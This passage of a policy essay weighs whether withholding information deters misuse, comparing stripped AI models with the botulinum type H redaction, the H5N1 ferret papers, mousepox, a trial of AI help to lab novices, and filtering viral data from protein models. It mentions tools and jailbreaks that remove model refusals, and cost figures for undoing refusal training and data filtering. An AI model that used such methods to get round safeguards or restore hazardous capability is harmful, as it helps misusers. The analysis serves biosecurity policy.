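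Even a confirmed case wouldn't settle whether withholding stripped models would have helped. Investigators would need to know which model the offender used, whether its answers were better than what a web search would find, and whether the offender would otherwise have found another model or given up. The forum user who wanted to make scam calls hadn't found a way past the safeguards without help. Before Heretic, other users would most likely have suggested downloading an already stripped model or trying a jailbreak, and either might have worked just as well.

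## Biology: redacted findings and the skill needed to use them

A gene sequence, unlike a stripped AI model, is no use to a misuser without laboratory work. Withholding the sequence may achieve little if most people can't do that work anyway, but it may achieve more if some people can and lack only the sequence.

Journals have seldom tested whether withholding details deters misuse. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (December 2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote that most if not all papers on research with serious potential for misuse had been published in full. They knew of no life-science journal that had redacted a paper for security reasons before October 2013, when two papers on botulinum toxin appeared without a key detail.

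### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which is made by bacteria, is one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had identified seven types, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins against them. Then a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, "type H", from a baby with botulism. None of the available antitoxins stopped it in the team's tests.

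The team described the new botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld its genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires. The plan was to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks Arnon for the bacterial strain |
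| May 2012 | Other federal officials ask for it too |
| October 2013 | Arnon's team publishes its papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence, and the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish the tests that show this |

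The toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the 2015 study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which she guessed might have been less potent.

The sequence was unpublished for 14 months, longer than it took for equivalents of GPT-2 or a refusal-free Llama to appear. Sequencing a bacterium was routine by then, but it required the strain, which Arnon controlled. The FDA scientists who eventually published the sequence also waited until the CDC's early results showed that an existing antitoxin worked, which made the sequence much less dangerous.

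Withholding the strain did more harm than withholding the sequence. Federal officials wanted the strain to test the stockpiled treatments, and NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (April 2014) describes their increasingly frustrated emails. Once the CDC had the strain, it needed at most 11 months to find that the antitoxin worked. At that speed, if the CDC had received the strain in 2011, it would have had the answer before the papers came out, and there would have been no reason to redact them.

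Withholding the sequence slowed defenders too. Eric Johnson, a toxin researcher at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR that his laboratory could have made the toxin from the genetic material and studied it. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests, which couldn't otherwise recognize patients poisoned by the new toxin. He also suspected, correctly, that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, which other scientists could probably have confirmed in 2013 by comparing sequences.

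The journal's editors expected Arnon to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists. They also believed federal agencies had approved the redaction, and deputy editor David Hooper said the journal would have been uncomfortable without the agencies' opinions, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*. In April 2014, the California department admitted the agencies had not asked for the redaction.

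Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, co-wrote the 2013 editorial, which praised the redaction. By June 2015 his view was mixed. He still thought the journal had found an effective solution, because it had spread the warning without the information a misuser would need. He also approved of how the strain eventually went to vetted laboratories under federal rules for dangerous agents.

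But Keim thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication. He also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone, since Arnon's team could have shared it confidentially. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the strain again. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release.

The case is better evidence for Keim's criticism than for his praise. Nobody seems to have misused the sequence, but the redaction may have prevented little harm. An existing antitoxin would have worked against the toxin, and Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon.

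Some scientists would have preferred to delay publication. A peer reviewer of one of the papers agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, made a similar suggestion. The California department replied that even partial publication would help doctors diagnose and treat botulism. Fouchier doubted this because laboratories couldn't use the papers to identify the new strain. A delay would also have held back the warning, which was largely a false alarm.

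### The bird flu papers

Fouchier had been on the other side of a similar argument two years earlier. He and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

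In fall 2011, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers before publication. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing them, but according to a National Institutes of Health statement (NIH, 2012), it recommended that they "not be published in full", a phrase that is easy to misread as a recommendation to suppress them.

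NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says the board had recommended publication "in a redacted form", without certain details that could enable direct misuse. Its later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says the board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the data needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no legal authority over publication and could only advise, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* notes.

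*Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider this, provided that flu researchers and public health officials could still get the full details. The government tried to set up a secure way to share them but hadn't succeeded by March 2012. "No agency was willing to take it on," board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*. Casadevall and colleagues add that officials told the board the journals had to publish all of the methods and results or none of them, partly because of export controls.

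That month the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm in the near term. They also thought the findings might help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu.

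The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable near-term misuse. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Both groups agreed the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive findings only to people with a legitimate need.

The board changed its mind because new information suggested that the work was less dangerous than it first seemed, and because members had learned that redaction would have kept the details from defenders. The reversal is therefore little evidence of whether redaction would have hindered misuse. The journals published the papers in May and June 2012, about five and six months after the original advice became public. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011,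 so some of the information was circulating before anyone tried to restrict it.

Afterwards, the board listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify limiting publication: the work creates a strain that could seriously harm people or animals, the danger is near-term, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and misuse would require little further information and only readily available skills, equipment and materials. The botulinum toxin appeared to lack a countermeasure until someone tested the right antitoxin.

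### The mousepox paper

A decade before the bird flu dispute, Australian researchers published a worrying result in full. While looking for a way to control wild mice, they altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox isn't dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a smallpox virus that overcomes the vaccine.

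The team consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, none of whom saw a reason to suppress the results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The Australian government didn't object either. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. The *Journal of Virology* published the work in February 2001.

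Some scientists accused the team of giving bioterrorists a roadmap, as the Federation of American Scientists also recounts. Holtcamp describes a more specific criticism, that the researchers and the journal's editors were poorly placed to judge the risk because they had no access to classified information about who might possess smallpox.

Supporters of publication thought it would warn other scientists who might create such a virus by accident. Publication also showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* describes later American research on countermeasures, which a White House official praised.

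Redacting the paper might not have helped much. Arguably the most useful fact for a misuser was that the change defeated a vaccine, and a redacted paper would still have revealed that. Experts could also have turned to the four earlier papers. Another Australian group thought the result was predictable and concluded that the team shouldn't have done the experiment at all.

Lewis and colleagues consider the mousepox finding more hazardous than the botulinum sequence. They think a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilization, whereas even state weapons programs have struggled to spread toxins widely enough to cause mass casualties. But anyone trying to misuse the finding would first have to obtain smallpox, which no longer exists in nature.

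### What novices can do in a laboratory

In all three cases, people disagreed about how much someone could do with the published information. Much laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills from a colleague or through practice, and written instructions seldom convey them fully.

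Past attacks are weak evidence about how much this matters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, but plots can fail for many reasons besides lack of skill. In 1984, members of another cult made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating salad bars with *Salmonella*. That attack was so simple that redacting research papers would have made no difference.

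A randomized trial offers better evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The developers' safety filters, which can block answers, were off.

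Participants then worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers supplied the equipment and the necessary DNA sequences, but no instructions. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

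Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had expected many more, as had the subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

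The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

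Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

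The low success rate in both groups may matter more than the comparison between them for judging whether withholding details deters misuse. Everyone had the sequences, the materials and the internet, and 94% still didn't finish. Withholding a sequence from people like these would prevent little misuse, because most of them would fail even with it.

Some hands-on skills are less of a barrier than others, however. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People can evidently learn some skills from videos that they can't learn from a written protocol, and videos are as easy to copy as any other file.

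### How far the trial's result extends

The AI models in the trial are more than a year old, and some of their errors were factual. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Better models can fix these mistakes even if users' lab skills don't improve. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors, and warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

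The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photo of their work for advice. But participants who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone might not have helped.

The trial also covered only one set of tasks, so it can't show how novices would do with a bacterial toxin or a different method. It was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers had already set up the laboratory and bought the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants also had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help, which made it harder.

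The trial didn't include trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that they can also use AI better, because they recognize wrong answers and know what to ask next. Johnson's laboratory could have made the botulinum toxin as soon as it had the genetic material. A malicious group with similar skills could have done the same, so the redaction could have stopped such a group as long as the group had no other source.

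I therefore think redaction affects a different group in biology than in AI. Withholding a stripped AI model mainly deters casual users, who could use it but wouldn't make one. In biology, the laboratory work already stops most casual users, so a missing sequence matters mainly to a few skilled people. If they can find the sequence another way, withholding it does very little to stop them.

### Data withheld from biological AI models

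Developers of some biological AI models, including Evo 2, leave data on certain viruses out of training. They have few other ways to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Protection therefore has to come from controls on data, weights and access.

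Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long the protection from filtering training data lasts. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of several sizes to find patterns in proteins, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

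Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss was greater for larger models. On one test, making the filtered models larger produced only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

The team then trained the filtered models further on the missing data, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost at most $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. At the same computing price, their figures imply a cost of about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and little more than $1 for one with 150 million. The cost rises with size, so it may be higher for bigger models, but at these sizes it is below the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023.

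The $79 covers only computing. Someone planning misuse would also need to know how to train a model and where to get suitable data. Maiwald's team already knew both, and the data came from an existing protein database. The tests measured how well the models made predictions, not whether anyone could use them to design something dangerous. Even with a fully restored model, a person would still have to do the laboratory work that most of the novices in Hong's trial failed at.

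Leaving data out of a model therefore gives weak protection if the same data is public. The protection could be much stronger if people who would misuse the data couldn't get it, which is the idea behind the main recent proposal for controlled access in biology.

### Giving sensitive data to vetted scientists

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and member of the biosecurity board, complained in 2013 that scientists had to choose between publishing information to everyone and having the government classify it. He defended the botulinum redaction but expected its benefits to be temporary because such data always spreads eventually. Casadevall and colleagues, including Relman, asked who would decide which scientists were responsible enough to see redacted data and whether the restrictions would ever expire.

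The five-level system that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026 answers some of these questions, but it is not yet a working scheme. Before the proposal, more than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up safety rules for early genetic engineering.

The proposal would cover only new data and keep the most sensitive of it in secure computing environments. Possible safeguards include tamper-proof logs of who used which data, limits on bulk downloads, and decoy records that would reveal a break-in. Approved users could not export even the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the model could give others the ability that the controls are meant to withhold.

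Researchers at hospitals and universities already analyze sensitive health records in similar environments, such as OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most of that work, so the biological version might need special computers or a partnership with a cloud company.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict laboratory measurements of what a virus can do more tightly than plain genetic sequences, because they think those measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities. But they acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn enough from the sequences already in public databases, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

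Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, just as withholding the botulinum strain slowed the testing of antitoxins. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They also want the rules to be narrow and clear, partly so that governments don't improvise worse ones after a scare.

The proposal focuses on viruses that could cause pandemics. Findings like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would probably fall into its strictest level. But all the examples in its four restricted levels concern viruses, so the botulinum sequence, which comes from a bacterium, would apparently fall into the lowest, unrestricted level.
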